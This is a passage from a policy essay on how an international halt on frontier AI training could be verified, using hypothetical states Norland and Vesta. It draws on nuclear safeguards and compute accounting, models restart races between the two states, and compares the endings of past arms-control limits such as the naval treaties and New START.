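Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them but may own reactors and even enrichment plants. Each of these states declares its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In checks called safeguards, the agency's inspectors measure the material, seal containers, install cameras and compare the state's records with what they find.

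The IAEA looks for the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material rather than trying to account for every gram. For plutonium, that quantity is 8 kilograms, roughly enough for a first bomb. The agency also aims to notice the loss in about the time a state would need to turn the material into a weapon, and this time determines how often inspectors have to visit. For separated plutonium, that time is about a month.

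This system has done fairly well, although by the reasoning of 1946 it should have collapsed. About 190 states belong to the treaty and only nine countries have nuclear weapons, though inspection is just one of the reasons. In the best-known failures, routine inspections missed work at places that states had not declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had spent about nine years trying to enrich uranium in secret, partly at a site they had been visiting regularly. In 2002 an exile group exposed an enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, roughly two years after construction began.

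The 31 months in Gan's model fall between those two delays. Two cases are too few to give an average, and the rules have become stricter since Iraq. An Additional Protocol, which the IAEA approved in 1997, requires states that accept it to declare more activities and lets inspectors visit more places and take environmental samples. Still, the cases suggest that a state can hide a large industrial project for years and the warning often comes from outside the inspection system. A warning also achieves little without a response, as in North Korea, where inspectors noticed in 1992 that the plutonium accounts did not add up.

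The consultants worried about inspection between rivals, for which the NPT is weaker evidence. Most of its members did not want a bomb, and the five nuclear powers it recognises do not have to open their weapons programmes to inspectors. Argentina and Brazil are a closer test. They suspected each other, and both had enrichment programmes outside the treaty. In 1991 they created a joint agency, which still operates, through which inspectors from each country check the other's plants. However, relations had already improved a good deal by then, so inspection may have confirmed their trust rather than created it.

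The claim that inspection cannot work when states own dangerous plants was therefore too strong, though it may still be true of determined rivals. AI is also harder to inspect in one important way. Nuclear material has weight, gives off radiation and cannot be duplicated. Chips are physical too, but anyone who has the file for an algorithm or a finished model can copy it.

### What inspectors would need to see

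The table compares what inspectors would have to establish in Norland and Vesta under a continued halt and under a higher common limit.

| | Halt in force, ceiling of 10²⁴ | Common limit of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | There are none | Each one stays under the limit and serves a permitted purpose |
| Chips | They run existing models or train small ones | They do the work that their owners declared |
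| Research | Nobody is making general-purpose AI much better or cheaper | Improvements stay within whatever the two countries allow |
| Experts | None of them has gone back to the old work in secret | Those legally working at the frontier do nothing more on the side |

A halt is simpler to check in every row of the table, but data centres would still be running existing models, so inspectors would have to tell permitted uses of their chips from forbidden ones.

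*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one approach, called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of everything its chips do. Inspectors check the register, and the owner then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

The lower the ceiling on the size of a run, the more of a state's chip time inspectors must account for to verify strict compliance. Suppose Norland has 100,000 H100 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together they can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 8% of that, so inspectors could rule one out by accounting for a little over 92% of the chips' time. To rule out a run of 10²⁴, they would have to account for more than 99.9%.

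However, inspectors may not need to verify exact compliance. The IAEA looks for the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb, and AI inspectors could concentrate on training runs large enough to be decisive. If training a decisive system took 10²⁷ operations, it would occupy all of Norland's chips for more than nine months, which would be hard for inspectors to miss.

The computing power needed for a decisive run shrinks as algorithms improve. At the rate of improvement that the MIRI draft cites, such a run would need only about 3% of Norland's yearly capacity after three years. It would also fall below the common limit, so it would be legal. Plutonium inspectors do not face this problem, because the amount needed for a bomb does not shrink in this way. Norland and Vesta would have to keep lowering their limit or restrict research, and research restrictions are much harder to check.

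### Finding the chips and checking what they do

Inspectors could use present technology to count chips. They would visit data centres, compare the chips there with the owner's declaration and install cameras to check that none are removed. Chips could also report their location by exchanging timed signals with servers around the world, but Scher and Thiergart think this probably requires chips that are harder to tamper with.

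One recommendation is to track chips from the factory rather than search for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and a hidden building may be hard to find. Tracking works best if it starts early, because inspectors who begin after years of unrecorded sales have to rely on each state's own account of the chips it already owns.

Checking what the chips are doing is harder. Scher and Thiergart describe several methods:

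- **Repeating work.** Inspectors rerun part of a declared job and see whether the results match. They need a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the code.
- **Measuring activity.** Training and ordinary use put different demands on a chip, which may show up in its power consumption, for example. This is unlikely to be reliable against a government that is trying to mislead inspectors.
- **Limiting connections.** A group of, say, 128 chips can exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside. Sending text to users takes little capacity, whereas training a large model across many groups takes a great deal. The chips can therefore run a model but cannot efficiently join a big training run.
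- **Attaching a secure processor.** A tamper-resistant device beside each chip records or restricts what it does. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

Limiting the connections between chips works much better under a halt than under common limits, because almost no data centre has a legitimate need for fast links between thousands of chips during a halt. National programmes operating under common limits would need such links for their legal training runs, so inspectors would have to examine what the chips are computing instead.

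Scher and Thiergart think that verifying many kinds of AI agreement is probably feasible, even at short notice, given enough political will. They say that the vast majority of the methods they discuss need years of research and development first, but argue that inspectors with enough physical access can often do without the missing technology. Their optimism therefore depends on how much access governments would grant.

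### Checking research

Research leaves far less physical evidence than large training runs do. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of the algorithmic advances behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Around half of these advances required less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide, so they could have been developed below the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold of 16 chips. Scher considers a cluster of eight H100s effectively undetectable.

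The other half could not, and ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones. Researchers eventually need a lot of computing power to learn whether an idea advances the frontier. Scher therefore suggests that inspectors review the code of training runs on monitored clusters for methods that nobody had before the halt. The review would make the results of new research difficult to use on the largest machines, though it would not catch the research itself.

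If the halt bans all new methods, inspectors can treat any new method in a training run as a warning sign. But if Norland and Vesta allow some research, new methods will appear all the time, and inspectors will have to work out whether each one came from a permitted project.

Many of the 28 measures in Scher's catalogue involve people rather than machines. Plausibly, only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter at the frontier, few enough for inspectors to know where most of them work. Inspectors could interview them, as the Chemical Weapons Convention already allows with staff at chemical plants. They could also station auditors inside AI companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978.

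Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective ways to detect secret projects, and governments could use both immediately. The US financial regulator offers informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could add asylum for whistleblowers and their families. The exposure of Natanz supports Scher's emphasis on human sources, although whistleblowers in a closed state risk much more than losing their jobs.

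A ban would also leave less research for inspectors to find. Scher guesses that criminalising frontier research would reduce the total effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The estimate is more plausible for companies and academics than for a secret government-backed project, whose staff would have little to fear from the police.

The biggest uncertainty is how much AI research will still need people. Once AI systems can do most of it, a secret project will need chips but hardly any staff, so inspectors will have fewer people to interview and fewer who might talk. The methods that are ready now would be less useful, and inspectors would have to rely more on technical methods that still need development. Scher thinks secret data centres are already the hardest problem and would matter even more then. A halt that keeps AI from reaching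 this point would preserve the value of human sources.

### The cost of being inspected

Inspection can fail even when the methods work, because what inspectors learn may endanger the state they inspect. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to show enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. For some weapons no level of monitoring does both, and states arm even though an agreement would be cheaper for everyone. In one of their cases, Iraq after the Gulf War, the government had reason to fear that inspectors who could go anywhere would also gather information useful to the countries that wanted to overthrow it.

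AI has the same problem. An attacker could use a full list of data centres to choose targets. Inspectors who read Norland's training code to check that it is legal might learn how Norland's best systems work. If Vesta obtained that knowledge, the response window would shrink, and the inspections meant to protect Norland could make it less secure.

The more inspectors make up for missing technology by reading code and watching engineers, the more they learn that has nothing to do with compliance. Better technology would reduce this conflict between inspection and secrecy. Scher suggests that an AI system could review a company's code and report only whether it had found forbidden research. Each side would have to be confident that the reviewer was competent and that nobody had tampered with it, but nobody yet knows how to verify either reliably. A more radical option is to make much of the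 research public, as Plan A proposes, so that there are fewer secrets to protect.

Inspections would put states' secrets at less risk under a halt than under common limits. During a halt, Norland and Vesta would still have old secrets to guard, including whatever their armies did with existing models, but those secrets would gradually lose value. National programmes under common limits would produce new secrets every month, and the most valuable would be in the places that inspectors needed to see.

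Scher warns that governments could use inspection tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A state that runs its own AI programme might cite this danger, sincerely or not, as a reason to keep inspectors out.

### How much inspection would survive a return

States that regained authority over AI after a long treaty-based halt would be much better placed to check each other than they are today. An inspectorate would have spent years tracking chips from the factory, and it would have a trained staff, agreed procedures and a record of where researchers went. There would also have been time to develop the technical methods that were years from ready in 2024, if somebody paid for the work. The chip inventory would be the hardest of these advantages to recreate, because a state entering a new agreement can leave chips out of its first declaration.

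All of this remains useful if the halt stays in force. Inspectors would probably catch a very large training run in a declared data centre. They would be less likely to find a secret data centre, and least likely to detect small-scale research. Premise 3 is therefore probably false for the most visible kind of breakout, but it could still be true for a patient government that had hidden chips before the inventory began.

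Under common limits, verification would be harder than during the halt but easier than before it. The inspectorate would keep its inventory and access, but it would have many legal projects to examine and more secrets to protect. It would also have to keep up with new methods, which was a problem for the consultants. While development is stopped, inspectors can learn everything they need to know about existing methods. Once Norland and Vesta resume development, the inspectorate would need experts who understand work at the frontier, and the national programmes would be competing to hire the same people. Premise 3 becomes more likely to be true as the common limit approaches the level at which a system could be decisive, because a state would then need less further progress to reach that level before inspectors noticed.

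A full return of authority to states would end the inspections, and the inventory would quickly go out of date. If the stock of compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, at least half of it would be missing from the records six months after the inspectors left. If it doubled every two years, the records would take two years to become that incomplete. Norland and Vesta could later agree on new limits, but they would have to start with a new count and rely on each other's accounts of what they had built in the meantime.

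A halt that began with a pivotal act might leave no inspectorate. Whoever imposed it may have watched every data centre with tools that no government had or understood. States would then take over a ban with no experience of checking it. The enforcer could give them its records and monitoring systems, but governments would need time to learn how those systems worked and to confirm that the results were accurate. A joint inspectorate that worked alongside the enforcer for several years before authority returned to states would give them that time.

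## How the ability to restart could produce a race even while everyone complies

Two hypothetical states, Norland and Vesta, could still be in a race even if both complied with the halt and inspectors confirmed it. Each could prepare to train a forbidden system as quickly as possible if the halt broke down, by keeping its engineers together, storing its old models and buying more chips than it needs. Latent capability is this ability to resume a stopped programme quickly because people, knowledge and equipment remain.

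Most of the thinking about latent capability concerns nuclear weapons. Governments could dismantle every bomb, but people would still know how to build one.

### How soon, rather than whether

In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, the economist Thomas Schelling (2009) recalls asking in 1976 whether India had the bomb, a couple of years after it had exploded a nuclear device. He argued that people who asked this question wanted to know whether India could make a weapon if it decided to, and hardly cared whether it had a finished one in store. In the same way, he said, Switzerland does not really have an army but could have one tomorrow.

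He concluded that the useful answer is a schedule of how many weapons a government could produce and how soon. The United States took about five years to build its first two weapons. By 2009 India might have needed a few weeks or less. Disarmament can lengthen these times, but it cannot make rebuilding impossible.

The equivalent for AI is how capable a system a state could train within a given number of months of deciding to. Two states that both obey a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations can differ greatly in how quickly they could train a more capable system.

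### Why Schelling expected a race

Schelling's argument goes back to a 1962 article, *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament*. In its 2009 form it has four steps:

1. States that give up nuclear weapons keep the ability to build them.
2. A responsible government prepares to use that ability, because it must assume that other responsible governments are doing the same.
3. When a major war looks likely, each government starts building as fast as it can, because it expects the others to.
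4. Whoever finishes first can destroy the others' facilities, or threaten to unless they stop building and let its inspectors in.

*Conclusion:* "Every crisis would be a nuclear crisis", and governments would feel a strong urge to strike first.

In this scenario, no government wants a war, and each believes it is defending itself. The argument doesn't depend on anyone cheating before the crisis, since plans, trained staff and spare factories could all be legal. Schelling does expect governments to hide bomb material, because enough plutonium for one weapon would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator.

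Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966; long extracts reprinted in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it*, 2026) argues that small differences in readiness could matter a great deal between two disarmed states. The state that expected to rebuild first would also expect to dominate the other, whether rebuilding took days or months. In September 1939, the United States had almost none of the munitions it later used in the Second World War, which delayed its part in the war but did not prevent it. A country whose enemy had rebuilt nuclear weapons first might not get the same chance to catch up.

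The book also describes how Europe's armies mobilised in 1914. A country prepared for war by taking the same steps it would take to start one, so a precaution looked like an attack. Russia could not mobilise fully without alarming Germany. But if it mobilised only against Austria, it could not switch to full mobilisation later, which would leave it exposed to a German attack.

### Whether the ability to rebuild could keep the peace

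Jonathan Schell, a disarmament campaigner, drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts in *The Abolition* (1984), which Ford (2010) quotes in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*. Schell argued that if one state rebuilt its arsenal, the states it threatened would rebuild theirs, restoring the old balance of terror and leaving the first state with no lasting gain. He expected that no government would start, because every government could foresee this. In his words, "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation". He wanted the abolition agreement to permit preparations for rearmament and to regulate how ready each state could be.

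If Schell is right, premise 4 of the argument against return is false, because the shared ability to restart deters states from advancing.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report similarly recommended that an international authority spread its plants across different countries, because the authority could not have defended them against the countries they stood in. If one nation seized the plants on its soil, others could then seize theirs.

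Ford, a former US official responsible for nuclear nonproliferation, distinguishes two kinds of latent capability to build nuclear weapons. Any country with a large nuclear power industry has some, whether or not it wants weapons. A government can also deliberately keep the ability to rebuild weapons, which takes much more effort. Experts retire, skills fade without practice, and a programme that produces nothing tends to lose its funding. The factories would also have to survive an attack.

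Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international politics whose objections Ford reports, thought that only finished weapons deter. An aggressor might seize a city before its rivals had rebuilt, expecting that they wouldn't fight a nuclear war to get it back. Waltz also expected governments to worry constantly that others could rebuild faster, and so to race to speed up their own production. Michael Mazarr, who edited a book on these "virtual arsenals", replied that states were very unlikely to adopt plans to fire weapons as soon as they had assembled them. Ford is unconvinced, because the faster side has a strong reason to strike the slower side's facilities unless they are invulnerable, whatever its official plans.

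Schelling and Schell describe the same sprint to build the weapon. Schell's conclusion holds only if the second state finishes before the first can use its lead, but Schelling thinks the first might prevent the second from finishing at all. So they disagree about how long the first state would be the only one with the weapon, and whether the second's facilities would survive that long.

The historical evidence is thin. In 1993 the director of the CIA said that India and Pakistan could each assemble nuclear weapons within a very short time. They avoided nuclear war, but their latent capability was not a stable end point, because both openly became nuclear powers in 1998. Ford cites a count of perhaps 40 countries that were technically able to build nuclear weapons in 1997, few of which did. But many of those countries had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, which no country would have in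 a disarmed world.

### Whether states that agreed to stop would still be so afraid

In *Freezer Burn, Part II* (2009), Alex Bollfrass accepts that every responsible government would have a plan to rearm. He doubts that a crisis would make governments carry out these plans, for two main reasons.

One objection is that a few nuclear weapons would not win a war. Bollfrass relies on Ward Wilson, who points out that the Union army burned Atlanta and captured the Confederate capital, but the American Civil War ended only when Union forces had surrounded the Confederate armies. Nuclear weapons destroy cities, and a small number of them would not defeat an army. This is a fair response to the idea that the first few bombs would let one country rule the world. It is weaker against Schelling's more limited claim, because a few bombs could still wreck a rival's nuclear facilities.

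The other reason is political. Bollfrass argues that the great powers would have disarmed only if their relations had improved and they had agreed on a strong conventional response to any violation. Schelling imagines today's hostility continuing in a world without nuclear weapons, but governments that expected a major war would have kept some.

Bollfrass also thinks that only the United States and Russia could hide enough material to stay close to having a weapon. Plutonium is easy to hide in a refrigerator, but a stock that a government could rely on in a crisis needs guards and specialists who practise turning it into weapons, and inspectors might notice either.

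Harald Müller, who also supports disarmament, objects to Schell's solution. Ford quotes his warning that deliberately keeping the ability to rebuild would reinforce the belief that nuclear war could come at any time. Müller also argues that it would preserve institutions with an interest in blocking complete abolition, which he calls "arsenal-keepers". He would accept such arrangements only as a temporary stage.

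The political reply is less reassuring for AI, because two governments could agree to a halt out of fear of the technology without trusting each other any more than before. If Norland and Vesta stopped because both thought superintelligence might escape control, they might still be rivals over everything else ten years later. After a pivotal act, states that never chose to stop could regain authority without having settled their old disputes, which is close to the world Schelling imagined.

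Müller's warning about institutions does apply here. A government department that had spent ten years preparing to restart AI development would have a strong incentive to tell its leaders that Vesta was about to restart its own.

### Norland and Vesta get ready

Suppose that ten years ago each country had 100,000 H100 chips, and that training a decisive system takes 10²⁷ operations. At the speed assumed earlier, the training would take 9.5 months. If the engineers have gone to other jobs and nobody has maintained the software, getting ready might take another six months. An unprepared country would then need 15.5 months.

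A prepared country has stored its best models and training code. Its engineers have stayed together and practised on small, permitted runs, so it needs only two months to get ready. It has also bought 300,000 more chips to run existing models, so the big run takes 2.4 months, for a total of 4.4 months. None of this breaks a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations if, as in MIRI's draft, inspectors count chips but nobody caps their number.

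Both governments now regain authority over AI and agree to keep the halt. Norland then restarts. Vesta notices a month later and immediately restarts too.

| Who has prepared | Time between Vesta noticing and Norland finishing | Who finishes first, and by how much |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14.5 months | Norland, by 1 month |
| Only Norland | 3.4 months | Norland, by 12.1 months |
| Only Vesta | 14.5 months | Vesta, by 10.1 months |
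| Both | 3.4 months | Norland, by 1 month |

The preparation times are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. Each country does better in a sprint if it has prepared, whether or not the other has. If both prepare, the winner's lead is no longer than if neither does, and the two governments have less time to respond. Vesta would have 3.4 months instead of 14.5.

Schell could point to the last column of the table, which shows that when both countries are equally ready, whoever restarts gets one month alone with the new system. That may not be worth the risk. Gan's model supports him, because in it an agreement lasts longer if the leader can restart at once than if it needs two months. A country would be in real danger if it let its ability to restart decay while its rival stayed ready.

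However, the middle column shows why a crisis would be harder to manage. Suppose Norland moves its AI engineers to one site and stops renting out its largest data centre. It might only be taking precautions, or it might already have restarted. If neither country has prepared, Vesta can spend several months finding out. If both have, two months of diplomacy would use up more than half the time Vesta has left, so its leaders might decide to restart just in case. Norland would then see Vesta restarting and conclude that its precautions were justified.

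As in 1914, a race could start even if both governments preferred to keep the halt. In this assurance game, each state would keep the halt if it trusted the other to do the same, but each would have good reason to doubt that it would.

### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

Rebuilding nuclear weapons requires plutonium or enriched uranium, which is hard to make but easy to hide in small amounts. In an AI program, the stored models and training code are the easy parts to hide. Nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy, so a halt cannot remove this part of latent capability. A country that is behind could also steal these files and cut its restart time to match its rival's.

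Files are of little use without chips, though, and a run of 10²⁷ operations needs far more chips than would fit in a refrigerator. In the example, preparation saves each country 11.1 months. About 7.1 months come from the extra chips, which inspectors could count. The other four come from stored files and practised staff, which are much harder to observe. Each government could therefore work out most of the other's schedule, and would have less reason to assume the worst than in Schelling's disarmed world.

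Visible data centres are also easier to attack. *Arms and Influence* points out that a state would not need nuclear weapons to destroy nuclear facilities, because commandos, saboteurs or ordinary explosives might be enough. These methods would presumably work against data centres too. The slower side in a sprint could therefore attack before the faster side had finished. The threat of attack might deter a restart, but it also gives both sides a reason to act early.

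The most uncertain point is whether a one-month lead would be decisive. The first country to rebuild nuclear weapons would start with only a few, but when an AI training run ends, the same chips can immediately run many copies of the new system. If those copies can do AI research, a short lead might grow. However, an AI halt does not abolish nuclear weapons. If Norland and Vesta both have them, the new system would have to overcome Vesta's nuclear deterrent within a month, or at least persuade Vesta's leaders that it could, for the lead to be decisive.

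Norland and Vesta would also still have their existing AI. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005, first published in 1960), Schelling argued that arms races might be more violent when they start from a low level, because a small advantage then counts for more. He thought Americans had stayed calm after the first Soviet satellite in 1957 because they already had so many weapons that no single achievement could upset the balance. By the same reasoning, a system slightly better than those already in use would barely change the balance between Norland and Vesta. Only a large advance would have the same effect as the first bomb in a disarmed world.

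A restart would be too slow to settle a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis, which lasted about two weeks. Even a well-prepared country in the example needs more than four months to train its system. But a restart could matter in a long confrontation or a war. Schelling notes that there were no nuclear weapons in 1939, yet one of the countries at war had invented and used them by 1945.

The country that finishes the sprint first might also be unable to control its system, having had very little time to test it. This risk has no nuclear parallel. If only one government recognises it, that government is still endangered by its rival's haste, and being equally ready to sprint does not reduce the danger.

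### During the halt and after each form of return

In the example, Norland and Vesta made all their preparations while the halt was in force. Any halt that leaves people, knowledge and equipment in place therefore carries the same danger, including a halt under a treaty where authority never changes hands. The danger is a reason to worry about returning authority to states only where doing so would make it worse.

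An enforcer with overwhelming power could suppress the race to be ready to restart for as long as it stayed. Norland gains little from being able to restart in four months if the enforcer would stop it in the first week. Readiness becomes valuable again once states expect the enforcer to step back. If the enforcer announces five years ahead that it will return authority to states, each government has five years to buy chips and rehire engineers, and will strongly suspect that its rival is doing the same.

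If states take over while the halt is still in force, they face the situation in the table. Returning authority to them adds no danger if they were already running the halt through a treaty, but it adds a good deal after a pivotal act, because nobody is left who could easily stop a sprint.

Under common limits, states would become ready to restart without trying, because the permitted work would keep them prepared. If the ceiling rises to 10²⁶ operations, national programmes would keep their engineers in practice and their chips connected for large runs. Ford attributes a similar latent capability to countries with nuclear power industries. Since this readiness wouldn't require a decision to prepare, a government couldn't reassure its rivals by deciding not to.

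Full return removes the limit that either country would otherwise have to break, so the sprint could begin on the first day. What followed would depend on how each had prepared during the halt. If neither had prepared, either would need more than a year to finish, and each could watch the other before committing itself. If Vesta suspected that Norland was ready, its leaders might start at once, even if they would rather nobody did, because waiting even a month would add to a gap of about eleven months.

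## What happened when states regained the freedom to arm

Britain began building two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the main naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s expired, according to the Evening Post's *Two New Battleships* (1937). Other limits have ended with less of a rush to arm, and states have sometimes taken control of a dangerous industry without racing each other.

In three of the five cases below, a limit ended: the naval treaties, a pause in nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961, and New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian nuclear weapons. The other two cases are the Ruhr's coal and steel industry, over which West Germany regained control in the 1950s, and the nuclear programmes of Argentina and Brazil.

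### The naval treaties, 1922 to 1936

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty. It stopped nearly all battleship building, capped new battleships at 35,000 tons and fixed the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3. The United States scrapped 30 ships, eleven of them still under construction (Walsh, 1944, *The Decline and Renaissance of the Navy, 1922-1944*). A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, added limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

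The Washington treaty ran until the end of 1936 and would have continued unless a party gave two years' notice, according to the text at the National Library of New Zealand. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline. Finke puts this at the end of a 24-year period, but the treaty was not yet thirteen years old. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, the ambassador objected to the ratio and denied that his government intended any "naval aggrandisement". A year later Japan demanded a fleet as large as the American and British ones, and its delegates walked out of the talks when the other two countries refused.

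By then Japan had been preparing for years. Hall (1982) found in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* that Japan's building programmes of 1931 and 1934 included many ships due for completion in 1937, just after the limits lapsed. Some of its cruisers reportedly weighed 3,000 tons more than the permitted 10,000. In 1934 and 1935 its designers drew up 24 versions of a new battleship, according to Navypedia. The smallest was 49,000 tons, 40% over the limit for battleships. The final design was ready in March 1937, and work on the first ship, the *Yamato*, began that year.

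Britain also prepared, but openly. The Ashburton Guardian's *Naval Building* (1936) reported that in July 1936 the navy minister told Parliament that work on two battleships would start as soon as the treaty permitted. A year later Britain had five under construction, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *HMS King George V (1939)*. Some of this was overdue replacement, because all but two of its existing battleships dated from the First World War or had been designed during it.

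The United States had let its fleet fall well below the treaty limits. President Roosevelt began rebuilding in 1933 with $238 million of unemployment relief money, and in 1934 Congress authorised new ships up to the limits. Congress first voted to exceed the limits in May 1938, by about 23%, and 28 senators and 100 representatives still voted against it. The U.S. Congress' *Naval Expansion Act, 19 July 1940* (1940) authorised a much larger increase of 1,325,000 tons, a month after France had surrendered to Germany.

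Walsh, who chaired the Senate's naval committee, wrote that a worldwide building race started "in full speed" when the treaties expired. But he was arguing for a bigger navy, and the order of events suggests that the rivalry began before the treaties expired. Japan had already invaded Manchuria in 1931 and then left the League of Nations. According to a history from the U.S. Naval Institute, governments in the 1920s thought that cutting spending on warships would make them richer, but by the mid-1930s they thought that building warships would end the depression. American and British leaders were not alarmed when the talks failed, because they were confident of winning any race.

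Politics within Japan also mattered. In *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty*, Asada (1993) uses the navy's records to show that opposition to the limits had been growing among naval officers since the 1920s. In *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, Fatton (2017) thinks the navy was doing its job when it opposed the limits, and blames the political system for letting it impose its view on the government.

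The treaties strengthened this opposition. Japanese nationalists resented a ratio that marked their country as inferior, and Hall argues that the ratio isolated the politicians who had accepted it. A prime minister who forced the London treaty through in 1930 was shot weeks later and eventually died of his wounds. A limit, especially an unequal one, can therefore intensify the rivalry that ends it. An AI agreement that froze Vesta permanently behind Norland might do the same.

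### The pause in nuclear testing, 1958 to 1961

By November 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. They had no treaty and no inspectors. The talks soon stalled over underground explosions because the Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory (Bowdoin College, 2023).

The three governments had never given up the right to test nuclear weapons. In 1959 President Eisenhower overruled his Defense Department and Atomic Energy Commission to extend the American suspension by two months, Time reported. When that extension ran out, he declared that the United States was free to resume, but it held off for twenty months even though some officials wanted to test.

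The Soviet Union announced on 31 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and exploded the first bomb of the series the next day. The series included about 50 tests, one of them roughly 50 megatons, the largest explosion anyone has ever set off. President Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, according to a chronology from ICAAD, and the first took place ten days later. The United States did not begin its atmospheric tests in the Pacific until April 1962.

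The Soviet Union could move so quickly because it had prepared. The U.S. State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961), an American intelligence assessment from that week, concluded that work at the test sites had been under way "for many months", although the decision to test probably came only in late July. It also judged that in the spring Soviet leaders had probably expected the United States to resume testing first. If so, they behaved much as Schelling predicted disarmed states would, with each government preparing because it assumes the other will act.

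No rule had forbidden the Soviet Union to prepare for tests. A few months later, Kennedy said that any new agreement would have to include inspection of preparations as well as of the tests themselves, according to Time.

The intelligence assessment gives two reasons for the Soviet decision to resume testing. Soviet generals had been asking for tests, most urgently for work on missile defences. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was also trying to force the West out of its position in Berlin, and milder displays of strength had failed. According to Realtime1960s' *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*, he said that Western threats over Germany had compelled him to resume "with an aching heart". Both accounts treat the Berlin crisis as a cause, but they differ on who was to blame.

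This burst of testing led to a new limit within two years. In 1963 the three governments banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, all of which they could detect from outside each other's territory. They still allowed underground tests, and carried out hundreds more.

### New START, 2011 to 2026

New START, which came into force in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspectors from each country visited the other's bases, and the two governments exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about weapons movements, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026).

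New START allowed one five-year extension, which the two governments used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, so inspections ended while the limits were still in force. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the limits for a year after the treaty expired. President Trump preferred to negotiate a better treaty that included China. China will not join until the United States and Russia make large cuts, according to the Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

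The United States had taken at least one step in advance. A budget law of July 2025 set aside $62 million, which could not be committed before March 2026, to reopen submarine missile tubes that the navy had closed to meet the limits. Russia had complained for years that such closures were not genuine reductions. *The New START Treaty* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Russia objected to the exclusion of 56 submarine launchers from the American total.

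Neither the United States nor Russia rushed to deploy in the first days. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, described a reported informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months were up, no talks were under way, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In July, according to Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), Russia's envoy in Geneva had blamed Washington for wanting to use its "breakaway nuclear capability". He presumably meant the launchers and warheads that the United States holds in reserve.

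In November the leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), also from Russian state media, reports that they agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war. This agreement does not limit how many weapons they can have. Without inspections or notifications, outsiders can no longer count deployed warheads precisely, so a modest increase could have gone unnoticed.

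Nine months is also too short a time to judge. Congress waited more than sixteen months after the naval treaties expired before it voted to exceed their limits. The experts NPR consulted did not expect an immediate race in 2026 but thought one could develop later. A race might develop partly because China, which the treaty never covered, has about 600 warheads and may have 1,000 by 2030.

### The Ruhr, 1949 to 1955

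The Ruhr supplied the coal and steel for Germany's armies in both world wars. After 1945 the Allies occupied western Germany, capped its steel production and banned it from making weapons. In 1949 the United States, Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg created the International Authority for the Ruhr, which divided the region's coal, coke and steel between German use and export. West Germany joined the Authority that November. The decision was so unpopular that the leader of the opposition called Konrad Adenauer, who had agreed to it, "the chancellor of the Allies".

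France soon proposed to replace the Ruhr Authority. On 9 May 1950 its foreign minister, Robert Schuman, suggested that France and Germany place their coal and steel under a joint High Authority, so that war between them would become "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". Six countries set up the European Coal and Steel Community in 1952. The Ruhr Authority closed, and the cap on German steel production ended.

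West Germany thus regained control of its industry, but under rules that applied equally to France. The High Authority could demand information from companies, fine them and, in a crisis, set production quotas. Unlike the international owner proposed in the Baruch Plan, it left the mines and mills with their existing owners.

German steel production grew from about 12 million tonnes in 1950 to about 34 million in 1960. France had good reason to fear German industry, but it did not respond with an arms race. It was much more worried about a German army. France proposed a joint European army, but its own parliament rejected the plan in 1954. West Germany instead joined the American-led NATO alliance in May 1955. It promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory, and accepted inspections by its allies.

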